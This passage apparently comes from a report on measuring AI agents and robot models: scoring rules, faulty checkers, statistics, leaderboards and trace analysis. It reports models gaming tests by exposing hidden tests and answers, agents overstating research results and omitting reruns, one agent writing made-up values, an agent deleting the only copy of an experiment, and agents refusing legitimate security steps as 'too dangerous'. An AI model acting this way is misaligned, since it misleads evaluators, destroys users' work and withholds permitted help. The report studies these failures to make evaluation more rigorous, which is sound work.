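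The last four agents identified the right object in 90% of the perception tasks but completed only 0 to 30% of them. They would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that only asked them to name the object. The strict counting rule widens the gap because it counts a task as failed even when the agent succeeds in two of three runs. The four agents completed between 30% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and 67% (Qwen3.8-Max) of individual perception runs, so they could often do the movement but couldn't repeat it reliably.

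Speed may also have affected the results. Each run had a limit of 30 minutes of real time, and some failed runs ended because time ran out. GPT-6 Astra averaged 11.5 minutes, while the others averaged 19 to 24.

#### What the score rewards

The overall score out of 100 is

5*J* + 10*P* + 5*M*(easy) + 10*M*(hard) + 20*L*(easy) + 50*L*(hard)

where *J* is target identification, *P* is the perception tasks, *M* is the short tasks and *L* is the long ones, each from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Astra's 45.0 is therefore 5 + 10 + 5 + 4 + 10 + 11. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned all of its 4.5 points by identifying objects.

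Half of the points come from five long, hard tasks worth 10 points each, while completing a perception task earns one point. This weighting leaves room for better models to score higher, but it makes the total hard to interpret, so the results by group are more informative. If all 30 tasks counted equally and identification earned nothing, GPT-6 Astra would score about 69 instead of 45, and Qwen3.8-Max would overtake GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 to 13.

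GPT-6 Astra's main advantage was with mechanisms such as doors and latches. Leaving aside failures caused by other stages, it succeeded in 94.1% of the mechanism stages it reached in the hard long tasks, compared with 7.1 to 37.5% for the next three agents. GPT-5.6 Sol matched it at moving loose objects, at 66.7%. Astra's advantage with mechanisms seems to come from keeping hold of the handle. Across 64 attempts by these four agents to open something, all 11 with sustained contact for more than a quarter of the time succeeded, and none of the 19 without sustained contact did.

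#### More information

Diao and colleagues repeated the short tasks with three levels of observation, each adding to the one before. The table shows how many of 30 runs succeeded.

| What the agent receives | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images, joint angles, position of the gripper | 19 | 6 | 2 |
| The same, plus speeds, torques and force readings | 22 | 4 | 5 |
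| The same, plus depth and camera calibration | 25 | 16 | 13 |

Depth added little to GPT-6 Astra's results in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*. Here too, Astra gained only three runs from the last step, while the other two models gained twelve and eight. Part of these gains may come from the calibration, which lets an agent turn a point in the picture into a position in the room. A finding that an input makes no difference may therefore hold only for the strongest model.

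When the researchers gave the models a video of somebody else's successful run, the share of stages completed in the long tasks rose from 36.0% to 66.2% for GPT-6 Astra and from 8.3% to 17.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, but fell from 8.3% to 5.8% for Claude Opus 5. In the task with the bowls, GPT-6 Astra went from completing no stages to completing every stage in all three runs. When the researchers added the list of commands from the successful run, Claude Opus 5 rose to 17.5% but GPT-6 Astra fell to 58.0%, perhaps because it followed commands that did not suit the new scene.

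### The Artificial Analysis tests

Artificial Analysis first used physical robot arms in its own laboratory, in AA-Robotics v0.1 (October 2026). The humanoid test described earlier followed in November as AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1. Each scored run in the humanoid test starts from a fresh copy of the model's practice notes and code, so nothing the model learns in one scored scene can help it in the next. This design tests whether practice carries over to rooms the model has not seen, whereas LIBERO-Agent repeats one scene three times to test consistency.

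| Task | Success rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to a goal | Arrive without moving a package | Every model, every episode |
| Toy piano | The last keys pressed match the melody | GPT-6.2 Astra 10 of 10 |
| Abacus | It shows the correct sum | GPT-6.2 Astra 10 of 10 |
| Conveyor | The part is fully seated on the cart, hand open | GPT-6.2 Astra 10 of 10 |
| Chess | The board shows checkmate, hand open | See below |
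| Box to shelf | The box rests on the right shelf, hands away | See below |
| Pour-over coffee | Enough water through the dripper, little spilled | See below |
| Watering plants | At least 60 ml in every pot, little spilled | See below |
| Dishwasher | The dish rests in the rack, hands away | 5 dishes in 90 episodes, all models together |
| Laundry | Every piece is in the drum | No model got a single item in |

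GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Forty of those successes were in the first four tasks, none were in the laundry task and at most five were in the dishwasher task, which leaves 16 to 21 across the 40 episodes of chess, shelf, coffee and plants. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 episodes and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

The rules that require an open hand or hands away deal with the tower problem, because the robot must let go before the result counts. The piano rule is less strict. Only the last keys matter, so a robot can hit a wrong note, start again and still pass. That suits a toy piano task better than a test of playing without mistakes.

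The published scores are higher than the success rates because failed episodes can earn partial credit. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0, Claude Fable 5.2 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol 53.7. Successes account for 61 of GPT-6.2 Astra's points, and the other 10 come from its 39 failures, which earned about 26 points each on average. Claude Fable 5.2's failures earned about 25 each and GPT-6.2 Sol's about 22. Partial credit narrows the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 from 18 points to 13.5, because Claude Fable 5.2 failed more often and so earned more partial credit in total.

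### Passing by doing nothing

Checkers for software agents also make mistakes, even though they can read the whole state of a database or file system. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined widely used benchmarks and turned the faults they found into a checklist. They estimate that such faults can distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

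In the airline part of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Some customers ask for something the airline's policy forbids, so the right outcome is an unchanged database, and an agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged. If another agent passes all of those tasks and scores 50% overall, it has passed only about 19% of the tasks that require it to do something (12 out of every 62). When the right outcome is an unchanged database, the checker needs to check something else as well, such as whether the agent told the customer why it refused.

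Some benchmarks have counted wrong results as successes. SWE-bench Verified, which has agents repair real software, had too few tests to catch some incorrect repairs. WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites, accepted "45+8 minutes" when the right answer was 63 minutes. Faults can also lower scores. In OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer, some checkers relied on websites that had since changed, so they failed agents that had done the task.

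Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws, and reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%. Repairs also make old scores incomparable with new ones, so a score on any of these benchmarks should be reported with the version of the checker.

Two simple trials would catch many faults in success checks before anyone publishes a score. An agent that does nothing should fail every task, and a known correct solution should pass every one. The same applies to robots. A humanoid that stands still never moves a package, so a walking task that forbids moving the package must also require the humanoid to reach its destination.

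## How many episodes are enough

Even with a perfect checker, an agent would get a different score each time somebody repeated the test. The mug stands in a new place, which may be easier or harder to reach. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it may make a different plan from the same picture. On a real robot, the gripper may slip on one attempt and hold on the next. These differences would average out over thousands of episodes, but few robot tests include that many. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the usual number at 10 to 60 episodes per setting, because people have to reset the scene and large models respond slowly. PRM-as-a-Judge's *Leaderboard* lists ten runs per task for the robot benchmark RoboChallenge Table30.

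### The range around one success rate

Suppose a robot delivers a mug in 19 of 20 episodes. Its observed success rate is 95%, but its true rate, the rate it would approach over many episodes, may be lower. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that produces a range containing the true rate in about 95% of tests.

The simplest method gives 85% to 105% here, which can't be right. Wilson's method never goes above 100%. For an observed rate *p* in *n* episodes, with *z* = 1.96, the interval is

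(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 20, the interval is (1.046 ± 0.135) / 1.192, or about 76% to 99%. The robot may fail anywhere from once in a hundred deliveries to almost once in four. Even 20 successes in 20 would give an interval of 84% to 100%. With 190 successes in 200, the interval shrinks to between 91% and 97%.

### Comparing two agents

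In the humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. If the episodes were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.61 × 0.39/100 + 0.43 × 0.57/100) ≈ 0.07

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 14 points, so the lead is 18 points with an interval of roughly 4 to 32. GPT-6.2 Astra is probably better at this test, but its lead could be small or very large. The interval for the difference is the one to check. The models' separate intervals, 51 to 70% and 34 to 53%, overlap slightly, which readers often mistake for a sign that there is no real difference.

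GPT-6.2 Sol succeeded in 41 episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. The interval for the difference runs from 12 percentage points in Sol's favour to 16 in Fable's, so the test doesn't show which model is better.

A tester can estimate in advance how many episodes a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each agent needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

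| True success rates | Difference | Episodes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 40 points | about 20 |
| 40% and 60% | 20 points | about 95 |
| 45% and 55% | 10 points | about 390 |
| 47.5% and 52.5% | 5 points | about 1,570 |

Halving the difference you want to detect between two robots roughly quadruples the number of episodes you need. Twenty episodes per robot are enough to tell a good robot from a poor one, but not to tell which of two good robots is better.

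### Ten tasks are not a hundred

The interval of 4 to 32 points treats the episodes as independent, but they come from only ten tasks, which matters more for some claims than for others. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of four tasks and in none of the laundry episodes, so for half of the tasks, the task alone predicts its result.

For a claim about these ten tasks, grouping the episodes by task narrows the margin of error. Every repeat of the test would include ten walking episodes, ten laundry episodes and so on, so the mix of tasks wouldn't vary by chance. The margin around GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% is then about 7 points, compared with nearly 10 for 100 independent episodes.

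For a claim about household and industrial work in general, the sample is ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's results vary so much between them that the margin of error is at least 26 points, no matter how its other successes were distributed. Adding tasks would reduce this margin, but running more episodes of the same tasks would hardly change it. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of such work, but Artificial Analysis chose them.

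When two models are compared on the same tasks, the uncertainty about one model's lead depends on how that lead is spread across the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra can't have gained its 18 extra successes in walking, where every model always succeeded, or in laundry, where none did. If it gained two or three in each of the other eight tasks, the interval for its lead on similar tasks would be about 11 to 25 points. The interval would be −9 to 45 points if it instead gained nine in each of two tasks and none elsewhere. Testers should therefore publish results for each task as well as the total.

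The ten scored episodes of a task also share the notes and code from one set of practice episodes. If a model writes a faulty script during practice, the fault can spoil all ten. Measuring how reliably a model learns would require repeating the practice as well.

### At least once, or every time

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each run, is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs, but it succeeds in all eight only 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. The chance of at least one success matters to a programmer who can discard failed drafts, while a company whose agent serves eight customers needs to know the chance that all eight runs succeed.

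Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, their test of customer-service agents, introduced the measure *pass^k*, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed. The older *pass@k* is the chance that at least one does. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimates are

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The tester then averages over tasks. For example, four runs form six pairs. If three of the runs succeed, three of the pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

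GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight of eight runs, was only about 25%. The model is long out of date, but its results show why testers have to repeat each task. If every task had the same 61% chance of success on each run, pass^8 would be about 2%. It was higher because GPT-4o solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Each run used the same request and database, so only the wording of the agent and the simulated customer varied.

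*CAST* (2026), on training agents to use tools, still reports pass^k. But pass^k doesn't correct for a faulty checker. An agent that passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing will pass the same tasks on every repeat.

LIBERO-Agent, the robot-arm benchmark by Diao and colleagues, counts a task as done only if all three runs succeed, which is pass^3 with *n* = 3. The table shows how this rule changes the results for its ten short tasks when agents receive the fullest observations.

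| Agent (September 2026) | Successful runs | Tasks done in all three runs | Prediction if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 of 30 (83%) | 70% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16 of 30 (53%) | 30% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 20% | 8% |

As with GPT-4o, the agents did better than predicted because their failures were concentrated in certain tasks. The rule also makes GPT-6 Astra's advantage over Claude Opus 5 look larger. GPT-6 Astra had about 1.6 times as many successful runs, but completed 2.3 times as many tasks under the rule.

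The three runs start from the same state and use the same simulator seed (the number that fixes the simulator's random choices), so passing all three doesn't show that an agent could succeed if the mug were somewhere else. The result for each task is also noisy, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has only a 51% chance of succeeding three times in a row. GPT-6 Astra scored 40% on the hard short tasks by passing two of the five, and passing one more would have raised its score to 60%.

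### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Ordinary significance tests assume that the tester fixed the number of episodes in advance. A tester who planned 50 episodes per robot but stops after 20 because the answer looks obvious raises the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist. So does one who adds episodes because the first result was inconclusive. Someone who checks after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will find a difference between two equally good robots about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

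*Sequential tests* let the tester check the results repeatedly during an evaluation. In STEP, which Snyder and colleagues developed, the tester first sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false alarm. With a maximum of 50 trials per policy and a 5% risk, STEP allots a 0.1% risk to each step, in which every policy gets one more trial. A program works out in advance which combinations of success counts justify stopping. After each step, the tester compares the totals with these rules and either stops or continues.

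Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to results from real robots.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per policy or condition | Trials STEP needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 to 13 |
| Folding a towel, after short and long training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 to 23 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | undecided |
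| Putting a carrot on a plate, two VLAs | 68% and 76% | 100 | undecided |

The ranges come from different limits on the number of trials. Raising the limit from 50 to 500 delayed the decision by only four or five trials. The researchers estimate that each of the two carrot comparisons would need about 500 trials, roughly ten times the usual number, to give a confident answer if the observed rates were the true ones.

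Older sequential tests also stopped early in the easy cases, so STEP's main advantage was in harder ones. Across three simulated tasks, it needed 392 trials per policy, up to 32% fewer than two earlier methods, which needed 554 and 578.

STEP accepts only success or failure, so it can't use partial credit. It also can't make up for a narrow choice of scenes. The 50 towel trials used five starting positions ten times each, so the result applies to those five.

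### Blind comparisons across laboratories

One laboratory can't easily provide many different rooms and tasks. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread the evaluation across seven universities that had the same type of robot arm. A central server gives an evaluator two policies without naming them. The evaluator arranges any scene, chooses a task and runs both policies in turn from closely matched starting positions. They then score each policy's progress from 0 to 100, say which was better and explain why. Hiding the names guards against favouritism, and matching the conditions keeps a change in lighting from helping one policy.

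To turn these preferences into a ranking, many leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy an ability θ and sets the probability that *A* beats *B* at

*P*(*A* beats *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

The ranking model assumes that all comparisons are made under the same conditions. But in RoboArena, a task may be too hard for both policies, or may suit a policy that does poorly on other tasks. Atreya and colleagues therefore added estimates of task difficulty and of how well each policy suits each type of task, which made the ranking more accurate.

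RoboArena collected 612 comparisons, each between two of seven policies. To get a reference ranking to check the results against, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 612 × 7 = 4,284 episodes. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. That is 200 episodes, or about 29 per policy. A conventional test with 44 episodes per policy on 17 fixed tasks ranked the policies less accurately. But the reference ranking came from the same scenes as RoboArena's comparisons, and partly from the same episodes, which favours RoboArena. Separating two nearly equal policies would also take more than 100 comparisons.

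RoboArena lets evaluators choose their own tasks, so it is poorly suited to isolating one cause of failure, such as a moved camera. It has also used only one type of robot. *RoboColosseum* (2026) describes a similar system that can run more trials on pairs of models whose ranking is still uncertain.

That saves trials but gives some models more comparisons than others. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study of rating systems using people's judgements of AI models. In the study, Bradley–Terry was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system from e-sports, handled uneven numbers better.

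### The Robot Intelligence Index

Different robot models often take different tests, so people try to pool the results. Playground does this in its Robot Intelligence Index, which gives each model one rating. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of outscoring the other model on the same benchmark:

odds = 10^((*R*_A − *R*_B)/400)

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had 2,051 points. The VLA π0, the leader in October 2024, had about 1,250. That gap of about 800 points gives GPT-6.2 Astra odds of 10², or 100 to 1, against π0. Claude Fable 5.2's odds against π0 were about 50 to 1. This implies that GPT-6.2 Astra's odds against Fable were only about 2 to 1. General language models held the top two places, and nine of the top ten models were less than three months old.

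The odds describe which model is likely to get the higher score, not how often either model succeeds. A model that scored 52% on every benchmark where its rival scored 50% would win every comparison and could end up with a much higher rating. Odds of 100 to 1 therefore don't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra completes 100 times as many tasks as π0.

The research group Epoch AI has a similar index for language models. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, so models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale. It calls a value on this scale "an abstract number" by itself and publishes curves that convert the value into expected scores on each benchmark.

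Playground also gives a more concrete measure of progress, the share of tasks on which the best policy succeeded at least 80% of the time. Across five benchmarks, this share rose from 25% to 43% in three months. Such a figure can be too high if testers pick the best policy separately for each task. A policy with a true success rate of 60% has a 17% chance of at least eight successes in ten episodes. If ten such policies each try the task ten times, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them reaches 80% by luck.

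A pooled rating also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability across different robots and tasks. Some ratings rest on little evidence. GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, had a result on only one robot benchmark. Robots' Last Exam, a test outside the index, can help check whether one number is enough. Sina Tech reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the exam's 16 jobs with free-floating grippers and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one, the reverse of their order in the index. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 17% of the time, so the exam doesn't refute the ranking. But neither model completed any jobs with the simulated robot body, so a model can have a top rating and still fail completely at realistic work.

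A model can rank high without being useful. GPT-6 Astra briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, but *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that it paused for seconds before each movement and quotes a researcher who called it "not very useful" at the time.

The index is good evidence that language models have overtaken dedicated robot policies on existing benchmarks, because GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over the older policies is large. It is weaker evidence about the order of closely rated models. Arena, which ranks AI models, shows this uncertainty by publishing the best and worst rank each model could hold given the confidence intervals. Playground sells evaluations and benefits when developers care about their ratings, which is a reason to check the benchmark results behind them.

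### The cost of a completed task

On the real robots of RoboDojo-RC, one of the benchmarks Playground tracks, the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens. These figures include the failed attempts:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt / success rate

At a success rate of 10%, an attempt therefore takes about 3 minutes and costs $11.50. Playground projects that if progress continues for a year at its pace since September, the best model will complete 90% of these tasks, at about 3 minutes and $12 each. The projected cost falls only because the model fails less often, so it depends on a three-month trend continuing for another year. At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would complete about a quarter of the tasks, at roughly $46 each.

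At low success rates, the cost per completed task is very uncertain. If the 10% came from two successes in 20 attempts, the Wilson interval would be about 3% to 30%, and the cost could be from $38 to about $410.

The cost also depends heavily on the task. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a test by the AI data company Toloka in which GPT-6 Astra selected objects with a two-armed robot. The model succeeded 90% of the time at about $5 per episode, or $5.60 per success. Playground's $115 covers only the model's tokens, so a buyer would also have to pay for the robot, the people who reset the scene and anything the robot breaks.

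## Reading the trace

A success rate doesn't show how an agent succeeded or why it failed, even when it is based on many episodes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that average pass rates can hide important differences between agents. Finding those differences requires reading the traces, but a single trace can run to thousands of steps, so testers now have language models do much of the reading.

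### What a usable trace contains

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides a software agent's trace into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent had before it acted, including the task, the tools and any instructions from the harness or the model's provider. The execution is the sequence of model outputs, tool calls, tool results and error messages. The outputs are the final submission, the reason the episode stopped, and what the checker received and decided. Without the checker's record, a reader can't tell whether a rejected answer was wrong or the checker was faulty.

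The trace should keep the exact text of tool results. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages contained a file path that included the word "benchmark", so a model could work out that it was being tested. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers discovered this only later.

The trace should also identify the model that answered, and the model's name may not be enough. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that one provider replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. They also warn that an agent may fail silently when it exceeds a provider's request limit, and the test then records a wrong answer.

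A robot's trace needs all of this, plus video, joint positions, force readings, the commands the model gave, and the movements that followed. The pictures the model received need a separate record, because a camera may have filmed something the model never received.

These records come from several devices, so their timestamps must follow one clock. In this invented trace, a robot has to put a mug on a tray.

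| Time (s) | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 12.0 | Model | Command to close the gripper on the mug's handle |
| 12.6 | Gripper sensor | Force 8 N: the gripper is holding something |
| 13.1 | Model | Command to move the arm to the tray |
| 15.4 | Gripper sensor | Force 0 N: the gripper is empty |
| 15.8 | Video | The mug is on the floor |
| 17.0 | Model | Command to open the gripper |
| 18.0 | Harness | Picture sent to the model, in which the arm hides the tray |
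| 19.5 | Model | Report that the mug is on the tray |

The sensor and the video show that the mug slipped out on the way, although the run would count as a success if judged by the final report alone. The picture sent at 18.0 seconds shows that the model could not see the tray when it made its report, so it presented a guess as a fact.

Suppose the robot's clock, which stamps the sensor readings and the video, runs two seconds ahead of the harness's. The force would seem to vanish at 17.4 seconds and the mug to reach the floor at 17.8, just after the command to open the gripper. A reader would conclude that the robot had carried the mug all the way and released it in the wrong place. The developer might then spend a week improving the robot's aim, even though the mug fell because the robot lost its grip.

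### What a score can hide

An agent can pass a task by taking a shortcut. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such episodes.

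| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the episode | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Even the lowest figure depends on how many cheating episodes METR detected, because an undetected one counts as a success.

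Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark has to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so evaluators should ask whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the environment. Some people would count finding the hidden tests as a success because it takes skill too, but a company that asks an agent to write new software has no hidden answer for it to find.

The harness can cause a failure that looks like the model's. Agents taking AssistantBench, a test of web research, are supposed to return an empty answer if they can't find the information. Kapoor and colleagues ran it in a harness whose instructions were to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents explained why they were abstaining, and the checker graded the explanation as an answer.

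A harness can also discard information the model needs. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on an ARC test in the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions. When the harness kept the reasoning and condensed the older material, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote a sixth as much. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 have a similar explanation.

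An agent can succeed at a task after acting unsafely. The agent described earlier deleted the only copy of an experiment to make room for a software build, which then passed. Failed runs also differ in how much harm they do. In an airline test, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Kapoor and colleagues point out that on web benchmarks, an agent that leaks a user's credit card details gets the same zero as one that declines to answer. Traces can also reveal harm outside the test. Anthropic used them to find intrusions into real systems in 2026.

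### Grading from the agent's own account

Research agents usually finish with a written report, but grading them on it is risky. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that shows why. Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. The technique had to beat a strong existing method. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

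GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers accounted for its slower training. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Both write-ups overstated the results.

The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If a useless technique's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. The traces show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left them out.

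The write-ups also described the techniques at length without making clear that these had little effect or came from earlier work. Owen and Bye say the descriptions were not directly untrue. A grader who checked every sentence might therefore have found no error and still reached the wrong conclusion because of what was left out.

This was one task with two models, so it can't show how common such reports are. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of the models' behavior was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that there were cases of the model "fabricating research results".

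### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web use, science and customer service. The 21,730 episodes cost about $40,000. The researchers then used GPT-5, through the tool Docent, to search 2,184 traces from four of the benchmarks for violated instructions, tool failures, obstacles in the environment, self-correction, checking of results, and cheating.

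By reading the traces, the researchers first found that an agent supplied with the airline benchmark τ-bench had real test questions among the examples in its prompt. There was no sign of this in the scores. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard its scores.

That left 1,634 traces from three benchmarks. The table shows how often GPT-5 flagged three kinds of problem, first in failed episodes and then in successful ones.

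| Problem | AssistantBench (web research) | SciCode (scientific programming) | CORE-Bench (reproducing published results) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 67% and 45% | 11% and 0% | 63% and 28% |
| Failed in using a tool | 32% and 25% | 98% and 100% | 90% and 84% |
| Met an obstacle in the environment | 56% and 2% | 44% and 28% | 40% and 11% |

Every successful SciCode episode contained a tool error, as did nearly every failed one. Comparing the two figures guards against the common mistake of reading only failed episodes and blaming the errors for the failures.

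The most striking contrast, 56% against 2%, is partly due to how an obstacle was defined. On AssistantBench, GPT-5 was told to flag an obstacle when the agent gave no final answer and certain other explanations did not apply. An episode without an answer can hardly succeed, so the gap doesn't show how much obstacles reduce an agent's chances of success.

Agents that recovered from a mistake were 1.5 to 3 times as likely to succeed, and those that checked their results were 1.1 to 1.9 times as likely. These are correlations, and a better model may check its work more often and succeed more often without the checking causing the success.

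The shortcuts varied in seriousness. On CORE-Bench, where agents have to rerun the code behind a scientific paper, DeepSeek V3 ran into errors and wrote made-up values to a file. On AssistantBench, agents came across the official answer online in eight cases. In some of these, the agent recognised the answer and carried on without using it. Anyone searching the traces only for access to the answers would have counted these agents as cheating.

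In May 2026, Kirgis and colleagues extended the work with 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks. They looked for faulty tasks, starting from patterns such as very low success across all agents, and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the stored answer broke the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database, a tool or the grading.

Without the faulty tasks, the average chance of solving a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents must therefore have averaged only 1.6% on those tasks. Some of this rise would have occurred even if the tasks had been sound, because removing tasks that agents almost never pass always raises the average. The case for removing them depends on the specific errors, which the researchers list task by task.

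Traces also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved about the same share of tasks reliably, but the simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into violating the policy roughly four times as often. Both models are old, but a company choosing between two current ones could run the same comparison.

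### From a few traces to thousands

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, checks thousands of traces against a written question and marks the ones that match. Kapoor and colleagues used it in 2025, when it was in public alpha. Kirgis and colleagues used it in 2026, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the traces.

Inspect Scout is an open-source alternative that UK AISI built with Meridian Labs. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also advised on its design, according to the center's parent agency, NIST. The tool's "scanners" search traces by matching fixed text patterns or by asking a language model a question. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lists seven sources whose traces the tool accepts, including Claude Code and Weave, in addition to custom sources. The tool can also compare a scanner's answers with human labels. A scanner can run as a scorer in Inspect,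 UK AISI's testing platform, so that a finding such as "cheated" appears beside the task score. The listed formats come from software agents, so a robotics laboratory would probably need a custom source for its video and sensor data.

Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of UK AISI, METR and the US centre, describe a method and demonstrate it in Scout. Their example starts with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles that each model attempted ten times. They wanted to know whether something other than lack of skill caused the low scores.

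Reading a random sample of traces is a start, but some traces deserve extra attention, such as successes with suspiciously few steps, episodes that ended close to a limit, and those where an agent solved a hard task but failed an easy one. In the Cybench traces, some agents declined a key step as "too dangerous" or gave up halfway.

The researchers first tried to detect refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but models refused in too many different ways for this to work. They then defined four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and outright refusal.

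Vague questions about a trace produce vague answers. Meridian Labs gives an example of a poor prompt, which asks only whether the model appeared to solve the task in a way the user did not intend. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave their readers a sequence of tests. The reader first checked whether the episode failed, then whether the agent followed the policy and reasonably followed the customer's instructions. If it did, the reader checked whether the stored answer conflicted with the policy or the database, or assumed one of several possible interpretations. The reader was to flag a task only if every test pointed to a fault in the benchmark.

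A language model then answers the question for each trace. Dubois and colleagues warn that it may start doing the task in the trace instead of judging it, overlook something in the middle of a long trace, or report an event that never happened. They advise telling it plainly that its job is to grade, dividing long traces into parts, and making it cite the passage that supports each answer, which a person can then check in seconds.

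Finally, people label a sample without seeing the model's answers, and the testers compare the two sets of labels. The sample must include traces the model did not flag, because otherwise nobody will find the cases it missed. If people read 100 unflagged traces and find no cheating, the true rate among them could still be about 3%.

### How often model readers are wrong

Testers usually report two measures of a reader's accuracy. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that deserve the flag. *Recall* is the share of items deserving a flag that the reader found. Cohen's *kappa* measures how far two readers agree beyond what chance would produce:

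κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

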